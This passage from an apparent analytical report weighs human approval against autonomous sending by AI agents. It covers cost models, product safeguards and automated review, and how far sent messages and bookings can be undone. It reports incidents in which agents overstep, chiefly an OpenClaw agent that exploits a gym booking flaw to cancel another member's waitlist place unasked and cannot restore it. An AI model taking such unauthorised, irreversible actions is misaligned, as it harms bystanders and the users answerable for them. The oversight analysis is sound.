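Software limits also have gaps. ChatGPT may use a connected app, the cloud browser or both for a single task, so a user who has blocked sending in the Gmail app but is signed in to Gmail in the cloud browser has left a second way to send. Sending in the app is a separate, named tool, so the software can block it. In the browser, a click on "Send" has the same form as a click on "Next page", so something, probably a model, has to work out from the page which clicks have consequences. Whether the user is asked for approval then depends on that model's judgement, even though it looks to the user like a fixed rule.

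Meta's design combines the two kinds of limit. A second agent, called Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. The software enforces this barrier, so Muse can't get around it by ignoring an instruction. But Sentinel's approval is a form of automated review. Sentinel decides which actions to allow and when to ask the user, and an agent can get those decisions wrong. Meta expects Muse to keep making mistakes, but fewer and less damaging ones because of these systems.

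The simplest software limits restrict who the agent can contact. Since late October 2026, some users in the United States have been able to text with their dots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dot can text only its own user, and nobody else can text it. If Boyd's agent had been restricted in the same way, it might still have sent him hundreds of messages, but it could not have messaged his wife or his other contacts.

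### Why a person should press send

The first argument for human control is that people take a message from the user's address as the user's own word. Three friends who receive an invitation from it may buy train tickets or turn down another dinner. That would explain why Stanton objected even to a harmless email.

Giving the agent a separate account would remove some of this difficulty. Microsoft describes how one of its employees, Omar Shahine, built a personal assistant on OpenClaw and gave it its own Apple ID and email address so he could text with it. This also means that a message from that address doesn't look like one from him. That works well for asking a restaurant about its opening hours, but less well for a dinner invitation, which most people would rather receive from their friend.

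The user also knows things that aren't in their email or calendar. Suppose the calendar shows that the user always eats with the same three people, so the agent invites them. Two of them stopped speaking to each other last week, and the user heard about it over the phone. The agent couldn't have learned this from the user's email, but a draft addressed to both friends would give the user a chance to remember. This is perhaps the most durable argument for approval, because it holds however capable the model is. It weakens as users connect more of their lives to their agents, but few people record the state of every friendship.

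The remaining argument compares costs. A question takes a few seconds to answer, while a wrong message may damage a friendship or lose a client. Let $p$ be the probability that the user would want to stop a given message, $d$ the probability that the user notices the problem when asked, $L$ the loss if the message goes out, and $c$ the cost of the question. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p \, d \, L > c.$$

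Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user takes ten seconds to check a message and their time is worth $30 an hour. Each check costs about 8 cents. If a bad message does $50 of damage and the user catches half of the bad ones, asking for approval saves money on average when more than about one message in 300 is bad. The threshold is far lower for a message that could end a working relationship.

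The argument is weaker when $c$ is high or $d$ is low. The value of $c$ is more than ten seconds if the question interrupts other work, or if the message is late because the user was asleep. The value of $d$ probably falls as the questions multiply and users stop reading them. Supporters of approval therefore have a reason to let the agent take trivial actions, such as searching and sorting, without asking. Letting agents only draft partly avoids the problem because the user has to open the draft and send it, though the user may still not read it carefully.

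### Is it still an agent?

The obvious objection is that an agent that keeps stopping for approval isn't doing its job. Futurism raised this objection about Operator, an early OpenAI browser agent that was supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. The outlet wrote that this "throws a wrench into the premise" of an AI that acts on the user's behalf, since the user has to check for mistakes before the agent can do anything important.

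Supporters of approval can reply that sending is a very small part of the work. Fowler calls the flood of email a constant distraction from more interesting work, and most of that burden is in reading messages, deciding which matter and composing answers. *Assistant* reads the inbox, classifies the messages, archives the unimportant ones and drafts replies to the rest, all without sending anything. In OpenAI's invoice example, the valuable part was noticing that the invoice was missing. Approval presumably took the tester a moment, and he was best placed to know whether he had already agreed something else with the publication.

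The reply is convincing for ordinary correspondence, where an answer can usually wait an hour, but weaker for tasks made up of many short exchanges. Someone selling a bicycle may get twenty messages asking whether it is still available, and approving "yes" twenty times saves little effort over typing it. Sood would never let an agent arrange a pickup at home, but thinks one sounds useful for answering those messages or negotiating within a price range the seller has set. Fowler concedes that his preferred setup is "far less capable" than an agent with full access to email, but thinks the security may be worth the lost capability.

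Bookings are harder still because other people are competing for them. A restaurant's last 7:30 table may go to somebody else while the approval request sits on a locked phone.

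## The case for letting agents send on their own judgement

If an agent has to ask before booking a restaurant table, the table may be gone by the time the user approves. People who want agents to act alone regard this as an ordinary drawback of approval prompts, and say their opponents tend to leave it out. They would rather the agent acted first and reported afterwards, as a secretary does with routine post.

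### What people already delegate

AI companies themselves compare agents to human staff. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo writes that wealthy people have always had assistants who anticipate their needs, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. She expects the real breakthrough to come when AI assistants understand a user's goals and pursue them without waiting for a prompt. Isa Fulford, who worked on ChatGPT agent, said much the same in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told developers in September 2026 that they could delegate to a dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff".

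An executive and a secretary agree on which letters the secretary will answer in the executive's name without the executive reading the replies. Some replies contain mistakes, which the executive accepts because checking every reply would be more trouble than the mistakes are. Anyone who accepts this arrangement can't object to an agent merely because it sends messages in the user's name that the user hasn't read. Their objection has to rest on some difference between an agent and a secretary.

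Agents differ from secretaries in important ways. A secretary overhears things in the office that never reach a mailbox, and may lose the job over a bad letter. People also care whether a person or an agent is asking. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that staff dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT contacts them for help (quoted in Willison, 2026). A secretary also would not send 500 messages by accident. Supporters can partly answer the objections about knowledge and volume. Reynar reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, so it may have more information about the user's week than most secretaries would, and software can cap the number of messages.

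A good secretary also works out what the boss left unsaid. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a new version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, under which models should understand the purpose of an instruction before applying it. In one example, a user who has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out. The same skill would have kept the clinic appointment out of the dinner invitation. But this user had asked for a message, and a model that is good at writing one may still be bad at judging whether the user wants one.

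### Acting unprompted, sending unprompted

OpenAI's dots are probably the best-known agents that start work without a request. Each has its own cloud computer and can work around the clock, and OpenAI calls them "an extension of you". On 2 December 2026 the company made them available on ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan. They can bring the user finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask", a phrase Reynar quotes from the launch. Inside OpenAI, dots start investigating a bug as soon as somebody mentions it in Slack. In one of OpenAI's examples for home users, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. Somebody then has to tell the volunteers, but OpenAI doesn't say in the example whether the dot or the user does so.

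Reviewers have liked agents that point things out unprompted. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) calls herself one of the biggest sceptics of such agents and says she had rarely found a truly helpful use for one. She set up a dot on a whim and, without typing anything further, began receiving notifications about things it had noticed, which "honestly amazed" her. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* was also impressed when his dot spotted something he had completely missed.

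I don't want to overstate what these reviews support.

 

Both reviewers praise a dot for noticing something unprompted and telling its own user, not for sending anything to other people. The popularity of dots is therefore better evidence for letting agents look into things unasked than for letting them write to other people unasked.

Other products go further. OpenAI says that customers "can require" the workspace agents it sells to teams to ask permission before sending an email. Grok Bot, the product that posted Shane Mac's bank balances in Slack, comes from xAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that develops Grok. According to the 23 November 2026 version of xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the bot runs most actions without asking, after an automated review. Users can also switch off the review, and the bot then acts with no check beforehand. OpenAI runs persistent agents like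 OpenClaw in its own business, and lists automated review and a separate identity for each agent among the precautions.

### What waiting costs

Incident databases record messages that agents sent, but not the damage to relationships when a user never gets round to writing a condolence note or a client gives up after four days without a reply. An agent that drafts a good answer and then waits for a busy user to approve it does nothing to prevent that damage.

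Grok Bot's rules show how requiring approval can make a user miss an opportunity. If a user's chat message started the work, the approval request stays open until the user responds or moves on. If a scheduled routine or an incoming message started it, the request expires after 30 minutes and the bot does not act. So if a scheduled routine finds a free table at 2 a.m. while the user is asleep, the request may expire before the user sees it, and the table may be gone by morning.

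The comparison of costs in favour of approval left this out. There, asking was worthwhile when the damage it could be expected to prevent, $p\,d\,L$, exceeded the cost of the question, $c$. Now let $w$ be the probability that the user's answer comes too late, and $M$ the loss when a wanted action comes to nothing. Asking is worthwhile only when

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,w\,M.$$

Suppose an agent can book the last table at 7:30 and must decide whether to ask the user first. In this invented example, the user would want the table nine times in ten and, if asked, would always recognise an unwanted booking. Cancelling costs $10 in trouble, losing a wanted table costs $20, and there is a 30% chance of losing it while the agent waits for an answer. On average, asking would save $1.00 and cost $5.48, including 8 cents for the question itself, so the agent should book. An email to the guests can usually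 wait. If a bad email does $50 of damage, the user would catch half of the bad ones, and the chance of a harmful delay is 1%, then asking saves $2.50 and costs 26 cents, with the other numbers unchanged. The same agent should therefore book the table without asking, but ask before it writes to anybody. If the restaurant charges $100 for a cancellation, the agent should ask about the table too.

Saving time is a weaker argument than avoiding delay. Simo's 20 hours measure household work, much of which no email agent can do, rather than the time an agent saves. Approving messages is also only a small part of the work left to the user. Someone who approves 20 messages a day at ten seconds each spends about 23 minutes a week doing so. The irritation may matter more than the time. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user who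 keeps project records in the app Notion complains of having to approve the same kind of update every time. The user asks for a permission that people could switch on, see and revoke, with confirmation only for destructive actions. Those updates change records and need not contact anyone, so the complaint applies only partly to email. The number of users who turn approval off for email would be better evidence, and providers could count it from their logs.

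### Limits that work without the user

Most people who defend letting agents send messages without human review still want limits. Nylas, a company whose software connects other applications to mailboxes, publishes a guide for developers who build such agents for email. Nylas recommends them for order confirmations, scheduling acknowledgements and routine status replies, and advises against them for anything that commits a company to money, contracts or a legal position.

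| Limit | Added message | Wrong recipient | Too much disclosed | Repeats | Unwanted booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient list | Only to people off the list | Only if off the list | Only to people off the list | Only to people off the list | Only if it covers booking sites |
| Standing rule | If a rule covers that kind | Only if the rule names recipients | Rarely | No | If a rule covers bookings |
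| Automated review | If the model notices | If the model notices | If the model notices | If it has the earlier messages | If the model notices |
| Delay before sending | If the user looks in time | If the user looks in time | If the user looks in time | If the user looks in time | Yes, but the table may go |
| Volume cap | No | No | No | Beyond the cap | No |
| Duplicate check | No | No | No | Only retries | No |

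A recipient list blocks messages to any address that is not on it. Nylas suggests, for instance, allowing a company's own domain and separately blocking executives and press contacts. Such a list would have stopped Chris Boyd's agent from texting random contacts, but not from flooding his wife with messages, because she would surely have been on it. As a second safeguard, Nylas's sample code takes the address from the incoming message, so the model can reply only to the person who wrote.

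ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages lets users build a similar list of approved conversations. By default, the user approves each message and its recipients. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) describes a button, "Always allow sending to this chat", that skips later approvals for one conversation. A friend in that conversation can then receive an invitation the user never wanted to send, or an account of the user's medical appointments.

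Standing rules apply to kinds of actions. Grok Bot's users can write up to 20 rules that allow an action and 20 that make the bot ask first, all in plain words. If an action matches both types of rule, the bot asks. xAI recommends narrow rules, such as asking before any external email, and warns against broad ones, such as allowing everything in the browser.

A further rule covers email that Grok Bot sends from its own address. An email that the user asked for in chat goes out once the automated review allows it, but one that arises from a routine or an incoming message waits as a draft until the user presses "Send". The software thus comes close to separating requested messages from unrequested ones, and this should stop most messages that the agent adds. It does less to stop the agent from putting too much detail in an email the user requested, and the rule doesn't cover messages sent from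 the user's own account.

Automated review could in principle catch all five forms, because a model examines the action itself. Grok Bot's reviewer considers what the user asked for, and does not count text from an email or web page as a request. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar system, in which users set their own rules and a separate check comes before a dot acts. Nylas, by contrast, tells developers to keep models out of every safeguard, because a model might reason its way around them. Using a separate model for the review reduces that danger, though both models can misread the same ambiguous request. Even xAI says Grok Bot's review should complement firmer limits, not replace them.

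With a delay, the application holds a finished message for, say, ten minutes and sends it unless the user cancels, whereas an approval prompt sends nothing until the user agrees. A delay suits a user who is busy but reachable, and who can cancel from a view of what the agent is doing, like the one OpenAI added for dots in December. Ten minutes doesn't protect a user who is asleep. Holding messages until eight in the morning would, but the agent would then lose some of the speed that justified letting it send on its own.

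Nylas proposes a cap of 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, with a counter that the model can't change. Google limits a personal Gmail account to about 500 a day, so a flood the size of Boyd's might barely reach that limit. Even 200 messages could ruin a friendship if they all went to one person, so a cap per recipient, perhaps three messages a day, would fit personal mail better.

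Repeats also have a more precise remedy, a key that the application computes from the incoming message and the type of action and attaches to the reply. If a fault makes the application send the same reply again, the server recognises the key and returns the earlier result without sending anything. This handles crashes and repeated notifications, but it would miss a loop in which each reply provokes a new incoming message, because every new message produces a new key. Nylas therefore adds a switch that stops all sending while the agent keeps reading mail, but somebody has to notice the loop and use it.

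A log makes "report afterwards" possible, though it doesn't prevent any of the five forms. Nylas wants the log to include messages that a safeguard blocked as well as those that were sent. A complete log would also help settle disputes like those over the South Korean user's text and Matt Robb's buyer.

A notice that an AI wrote the message doesn't stop an unwanted message from being sent either, but a guest who reads it can ask the user whether the invitation is real before buying a train ticket. Such notices are not guaranteed. One person who spoke to Fortune (2026) about the Apple Messages plugin objected that the people he texts would never learn that ChatGPT had access to the conversation. Notices are easier to manage when the agent has its own address. OpenAI plans to give dots their own addresses, according to Ortiz.

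### How an agent could earn more freedom

All of these limits can fail together on a case that nobody foresaw. For example, an agent might send an invitation to two friends who have stopped speaking. One invitation is far below any cap, a standing rule may allow invitations, and a reviewing model has no more information about the quarrel than the agent has. Defenders of unattended sending can accept this and reply that employers face the same problem with new staff. Employers start new staff on small tasks and give them broader responsibilities as they prove reliable.

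Products differ widely in how much evidence they require before an agent can send without approval. On many of Grok Bot's approval requests, one click on "Always allow" performs the action and saves a rule that lets similar actions run without approval. Nylas asks developers to have the agent only write drafts for at least 14 days, and to keep human approval if it would have sent one wrong message. It then asks them to run the whole system with only the final sending step disabled, and to compare the agent's choices with a person's on at least 100 real messages. After that the agent may send, but no more than five messages an hour on the first day.

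A hundred messages is less proof than it sounds. If an agent makes a mistake with probability $r$ on each message, independently, the chance of a clean run of $n$ messages is $(1-r)^n$. To rule out an error rate of $r$ with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which requires about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

A run of 100 messages with no bad ones therefore rules out only error rates above about 3%. At 50 messages a day, an agent with a 3% error rate would send one or two bad ones daily. In the earlier example, asking first stopped being worthwhile when fewer than about one message in 300 was bad, and it takes about 900 clean messages to show that an agent has reached that level. A busy support desk may send that many in a week, but a household might need most of a year.

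Even a long record of approvals is poor evidence if the user clicked without reading. A better test would have the user decide how to handle a sample of messages before seeing the agent's choice, and would log both decisions. The record should count drafts the user rewrote or discarded. It should also count messages the user wanted that the agent failed to send, since sending such messages is the supposed benefit of letting it act on its own judgement. It should separate different kinds of message, because 900 good replies about delivery times are no evidence that the agent handles condolences well. If the agent's underlying model changes, the agent should have to repeat at least part of the test.

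Even a long, good record can't rule out a rare mistake with very large consequences, so how freely an agent may send should also depend on the worst message it could send. Nylas reserves full automation for mail where "a wrong send is recoverable", but it also warns that a message can't be recalled once it is in someone's inbox. A wrong send is therefore recoverable only if the sender can repair the damage another way, such as with a correction or an apology.

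## Can a sent message, a public post or a booking be undone?

Some channels let users take back a sent message. A WhatsApp user, for example, can delete a message from the recipient's phone a day after sending it. Supporters of draft-only access often argue that sending is the one step nobody can take back, which is not literally true of these channels. The more serious version of the claim is that an outbound action's effects on other people remain, whatever happens to the message itself.

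Suppose the user only wanted a list of restaurants, but the agent emailed the dinner guests. The email leaves a record in three inboxes. The guests also learn from it about dinner on Friday and perhaps about Thursday's clinic appointment. Because the email is an invitation, any guest who accepts has an arrangement with the user. Deleting the email removes the record, but guests who have already read it still know what was in it and still expect to eat on Friday.

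### How long a user has to take a message back

Gmail's "Undo" button works only during a short delay before the email is sent. According to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, the user can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains that Gmail holds the email during that time and that the sender can't get it back once it has gone. The button appears on the screen where somebody has just clicked "Send". An agent that sends through a connector doesn't use that screen, so its emails probably leave with no delay.

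Outlook can recall a sent message by deleting it from the recipient's mailbox, but only if the sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organisation. For personal accounts, Microsoft instead offers a delay of up to 30 seconds before an email is sent, and describes the email after that as "out of your control". Microsoft's support page for users limits recall to unread messages. But according to its *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, which is for administrators, the newer system also deletes messages that people have read, unless an administrator turns this off. It can't delete a copy that a recipient forwarded manually. If the organisation has put a mailbox under a legal hold, the recalled message still turns up in a search for evidence.

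Chat apps give users more leeway to undo a message, but the change leaves traces. According to Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone*, a user has two minutes to unsend an iMessage. A notice then appears in the conversation, and a contact with older software may still see the original. Users can also edit a message up to five times within 15 minutes, according to Apple's *How to edit messages on your iPhone*, and the word "Edited" then appears under it.

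WhatsApp users can delete a sent message for up to two days, according to the British consumer organisation Which?, but the recipient sees a note that the sender deleted a message. Daily News (2025), a South African newspaper, writes that this note sends the recipient's curiosity "into overdrive". A recipient who finds a deleted message from 3 a.m. will probably ask about it, and the user then has to explain a message that the recipient never read. The Independent's *WhatsApp Delete for Everyone will not always actually unsend your messages* reported that, when WhatsApp introduced the feature in 2017, the company warned that the recipient might read the message before it was deleted and that the sender would not learn of a failed deletion.

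All of these time limits suit a person who has just typed something and regrets it. Like the couple in Portland, a user whose agent has sent a message may not know that it exists. Suppose a user looks through the agent's activity every four hours, and the agent is equally likely to send a message at any moment in between. The chance that the user looks within a window of length $w$ is then $w$ divided by four hours:

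| Channel | Time allowed | Chance that the user looks in time |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, or a personal Outlook account | 30 seconds at most | 0.2% |
| iMessage, to unsend | 2 minutes | 0.8% |
| iMessage or WhatsApp, to edit | 15 minutes | 6% |
| WhatsApp, to delete | About 2 days | 100% |

A notification when the message is sent would improve these odds for a user who is awake and holding the phone, but it would still be hard to read it, work out that something is wrong and find the right button within 30 seconds. Only WhatsApp's limit is long enough for someone who checks a few times a day, and by then most friends will have read the message.

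Cancelling before delivery is the only method here that keeps the recipient from learning anything and leaves nothing to repair. That is a good argument for building a delay into the agent's own software. The delay could last ten minutes, like the one described earlier, which is 20 times Gmail's maximum.

Deleting a public post may not remove every copy of it. On X, deleting a post removes it from the author's account, along with any plain reposts. X's help pages warn that it can't remove text that others have copied into their own posts, or copies on other websites. A post to a closed group, such as the one that shared Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company Slack, is less likely to spread, but deleting it would not have undone the disclosure to any executive who had already read it.

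### What the recipient knows and believes

After someone has read a message, the user can only give them more information. If the message was false, the user can send a correction, but psychologists have found that corrections work less well than one might hope. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Participants generally remembered the correction, but many still blamed the paint and gas when asked to explain the thick smoke.

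In one experiment, people who read a false report about a fire relied on it less when the correction included another explanation of the fire. This suggests that "please ignore my last email" is a poor correction, and that "I was only looking for restaurants, and my AI agent sent invitations by itself" is better because it gives the guest another explanation for the email. The experiment tested strangers reading about a fire, though, so the result may not apply to a friend, who can call and ask what happened.

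A correction doesn't help when the message was true. If the agent has told the guests about the clinic, the user can ask them to keep it to themselves, or say nothing and hope they only skimmed the email. Denying it would be a lie. Disclosure is the clearest case of social irreversibility because the harm is that other people know something, and the user can't make them forget it.

### What the message did

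In *How to Do Things with Words*, lectures published in 1962, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to sentences that perform acts, such as making a bet, naming a ship or promising. Someone who says "I promise to be there" in the right circumstances has made a promise, not just described one. Austin called the act performed in saying something illocutionary, and the effects that saying it has on people perlocutionary. In the dinner example, inviting the guests is the illocutionary act, and a guest buying a train ticket is a perlocutionary effect.

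Austin also held that such acts can misfire. If a passer-by grabs the bottle, smashes it against the hull and shouts a name, the ship still has no name, because the passer-by had no authority to give it one. The user could argue that the agent's email misfired in the same way, since only the user was entitled to invite people to the dinner and never did so. This seems right about whether the invitation was valid, but the guests may still act on it. Everyone at the launch can see that a stranger has seized the bottle, whereas the guests see an ordinary invitation from a friend's address and buy tickets.

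In *Undoing things with words* (2020), the philosopher Laura Caponetto sorts the ways of undoing such an act into annulment, retraction and amendment. Annulling an invitation means pointing out that it was never valid ("I didn't write that, my agent did"). Retracting it means cancelling the commitments it created ("I'm afraid I have to call off Friday"), and amending it means adjusting them ("could we make it just drinks?"). All three can work on the illocutionary act, so Austin's ideas allow for undoing some things by speaking. They also show why undoing is a second act, with its own audience and effects. Whichever the user chooses, the guest has still paid for the ticket and may have turned down another dinner.

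How much a second act can do depends on what the message did:

- If the agent made an offer or an invitation, the user can usually withdraw it alone, at least until somebody accepts.
- If it made a promise, such as a report by Monday, only the person who received the promise can release the user from it. The user has to ask, and the answer may be no.
- If it accepted something, the other side may already have stopped looking for anyone else.
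- If it accused somebody, the user can withdraw the accusation, but the accused person may go on wondering where the agent got the idea.
- If it disclosed something, there is no opposite act to perform.

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Relations in Public* (1971), described a person who apologises as splitting into two parts, one that takes the blame and one that sides with the rule that was broken. An apology can therefore restore trust in how the person will behave next time, but it can't cancel the offence, because apologising means admitting that the offence happened.

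### Cancelling a booking

Bookings look like the easiest of these acts to undo, because businesses have a standard cancellation procedure and often allow much more time than email services do. If a flight is at least a week away, US rules generally require airlines either to let passengers cancel without charge for 24 hours after booking or to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. Many hotels allow free cancellation until a day or two before arrival. A user who checks on the agent every four hours has plenty of time to cancel under either the airline or the hotel policy.

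Whether a user can cancel a booking for free depends more on the date it is for than on when the agent made it. If an agent reserves a table at noon for 7:30 the same evening, at a restaurant that charges for cancellations within 24 hours, there is no free cancellation period. A user who doesn't know about the table won't turn up, and restaurants may charge a no-show fee for each person. The reservation site OpenTable has long had a policy of closing the accounts of diners who miss four bookings in a year, so unrequested bookings could also damage the user's standing with the site.

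European consumer law recognises that a cancelled booking may leave the business with a loss. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but it excludes hotel rooms, car hire, catering and leisure services booked for a specific date. According to its preamble, this is because the business has set aside capacity that it may find difficult to fill if the customer cancels.

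There is also the person who wanted the place in the meantime. Suppose the agent takes the last table and the user cancels after $t$ hours. If parties looking for a table at that time arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, the chance that at least one of them finds the restaurant full because of the agent is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If one party asks for the table every two hours on average, the probability that somebody is turned away is 95% when the booking stands for six hours and 8% when the user cancels after ten minutes. However many parties ask, only one could have had the table, so the agent has kept at most one from eating there. That party may be just as happy at another restaurant. But the cancellation helps them only if they check again, and neither they nor the user will ever find out what happened.

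### The gym waiting list in Melbourne

The best-known case of an agent taking a stranger's place happened at a gym in Melbourne. Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian software company Affinda, was running OpenClaw on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He had already used it for his emails, calendar and restaurant bookings, according to a BBC report republished as Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. In April 2026 he asked it to book popular classes at his gym. On 10 August, Australia's ABC News reported what followed, identifying him only as Andrew.

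The agent first found a way to book classes well before the gym meant to release them. Later, when Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Fox News points out that he had not told it to remove anyone. The booking software did not properly check who was cancelling a place. The agent tested this by cancelling the place of the member who was first on the list, which worked but still left Bird without a place in the class. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already", it wrote, in a message quoted in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026).

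Bird immediately asked the agent to reverse the cancellation. It replied, "Bad news — I can't add them back". According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent explained that the software's authorisation checks were apparently stricter for adding a member to the list than for removing one. An agent can therefore take an action easily and may discover only afterwards that it can't reverse it.

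The gym's staff could presumably have put the member back by hand, in the right position, if somebody had told them before the class. Bird had the agent write a report about the flaw. Fox News says it was addressed to the software provider, while the BBC mentions the gym's owners. Neither mentions a request to give the member their place back. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* also includes an apology from the agent, "sorry about that". If the agent said this in its chat with Bird, it was apologizing to Bird and not to the member who lost their place.

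It is hard to say how much the other member lost, because first place on a waiting list only gets someone into a class if another person drops out. The member may never have learned why their name disappeared from the list.

Bird's own account, written months before the ABC report, is milder. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he wrote that the agent "could" cancel other members' reservations and bump them off the waiting list, but not that it had done so. His post doesn't mention positions on a list or a request to undo anything. Bird also wrote that the agent could book months ahead, while Fox News reported several weeks.

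Bird may have left out the removal because it was embarrassing to describe on his employer's website, or the story may have been exaggerated as it was retold. ABC quoted the agent's messages, which are better evidence than a recollection. But the agent itself generated the statement that the cancellation "went through", just as ChatGPT generated the statement that it had emailed the FBI. The gym's booking records would show what happened, but nobody has published them.

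Others have doubted the whole story. Information Age quotes a popular Reddit comment whose writer distrusted Bird's account because he sells AI products. Bird declined an interview with the BBC, which found that he had deleted his post without explaining why. Parts of the deleted post are still public, because the BBC quoted from it and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* still displays its opening lines.

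The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security, published advice on the case the next day. ASD (2026) stressed that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. It recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect outside services or other users. The notice relies on ABC's reporting, so it doesn't add evidence that the removal happened. The advice is sound either way, because Bird could easily have decided whether to remove the person in first place if the agent had asked him beforehand.

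OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the same thing could happen with other agent software, but that the latest models from the leading companies would usually refuse to do it. If he is right, such acts should become rarer, but ordinary bookings that take the last place would not, because there is no reason for a model to refuse them.

### When a short explanation is enough

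Most messages are not like the gym case. The email from Katie Jacobs Stanton's assistant apparently left nothing to repair. People sent emails to the wrong person before agents existed, and they usually corrected the mistake in a line or two. If an agent invites guests too early and the user tells them so ten minutes later, they will most likely just tease the user. These cases feel very different from a leaked diagnosis, which is a reason to doubt that every outbound action is irreversible.

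People may also come to accept "an agent sent that" as an excuse. The line "Sent from my iPhone" is a precedent. In a 2012 experiment, Caleb Carr and Chelsea Stefaniak found that readers judged an email with mistakes more leniently when it ended with that line, apparently because they blamed some of the mistakes on the phone. As more people use agents, more recipients will have had an agent send something they didn't ask for, which should make them more forgiving.

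I think the excuse has limits, though.

Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* separates excuses from justifications. A person who justifies an act accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while a person who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. "An agent sent that" is an excuse, and recipients may want the user to accept responsibility instead. In a 2016 study by Roy Lewicki, Beth Polin and Robert Lount, participants rated accepting responsibility as the most important of six components of an apology, followed by an offer of repair. "I let an agent use my email and should have checked it" is therefore likely to work better than blaming the software.

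People can also blame an agent falsely, and the more often they do, the less the excuse helps those for whom it is true. Someone who regrets an angry midnight email could say an agent sent it, and the recipient couldn't tell without a log. If recipients routinely accept the excuse, they have a reason to doubt genuine messages too. A friend who gets a real invitation may write back to ask whether the user meant it.

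Even a perfect excuse only affects how people judge the user. That helps with an awkward invitation, where most of the damage is to the guests' opinion of their host, but it doesn't restore the gym member's lost place.

### What remains after the best correction

Social irreversibility is better treated as a matter of degree than as a property that all sent messages share. The useful measure is residual harm, the harm that remains after the best available correction has been made. Here are five examples, from least to most, assuming that the user notices within a few hours:

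| What the agent did | Best available correction | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sent four copies of an invitation the user wanted | A one-line apology, or none | Almost none |
| Booked a table the user didn't want | Free cancellation the same day | Perhaps another party's evening at that restaurant |
| Removed a gym member from a waiting list | Asking the gym to restore the place | None if the gym acts in time, otherwise perhaps a missed class |
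| Invited a friend to a dinner that isn't happening | An explanation, and paying for the train ticket | Disappointment, and the other plans the friend turned down |
| Told an office channel about a clinic appointment | Deletion, and a request for discretion | Colleagues know, for as long as they remember |

The order in the table depends on the circumstances. A missed Pilates class is a nuisance, but the same act on a waiting list for a medical appointment could belong at the bottom. A close friend may laugh off the cancelled dinner, and colleagues may not care about a routine check-up. The speed of the correction also matters, since the friend who hears within five minutes hasn't bought a ticket yet.

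Residual harm also changes the earlier comparison of costs, in which $L$ stood for the loss if a bad message goes out. Users normally try to repair the damage, so $L$ should be the cost of the repair, $k$, plus the residual harm when the correction comes after a time $t$:

$$L = k + R(t).$$

For the four invitations, $R$ is close to zero and $k$ is perhaps a minute of the user's time, or 50 cents at $30 an hour. If a check costs 8 cents and catches half of the bad messages, asking first would be worthwhile only if about one message in three were bad. For the clinic appointment, $k$ is just as small, but $R$ may be very large, and once the colleagues have read the message, it hardly depends on how fast the user reacts. A user can therefore consistently let an agent send routine invitations and still want to see any message that draws on medical records.

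## Who is harmed: recipients, bystanders and the user's reputation

Unlike the user, recipients and third parties cannot choose the agent or disconnect it, yet they often bear more of the harm. A friend who bought a train ticket to a cancelled dinner never agreed to deal with an agent, and neither did a gym member who lost a place on a waiting list.

### Thank-you notes nobody wanted

The AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives agents built on several companies' models their own computers and Gmail accounts, and usually a new goal each week. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked the ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

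The agents mostly wrote emails. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers' page about that week, they sent hundreds of unsolicited messages of appreciation to software developers and educators. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. By Christmas Day, the agents had received one confirmed warm reply, from someone who runs a chair-caning business. A model wrote the page's summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies, so the counts could be slightly off.

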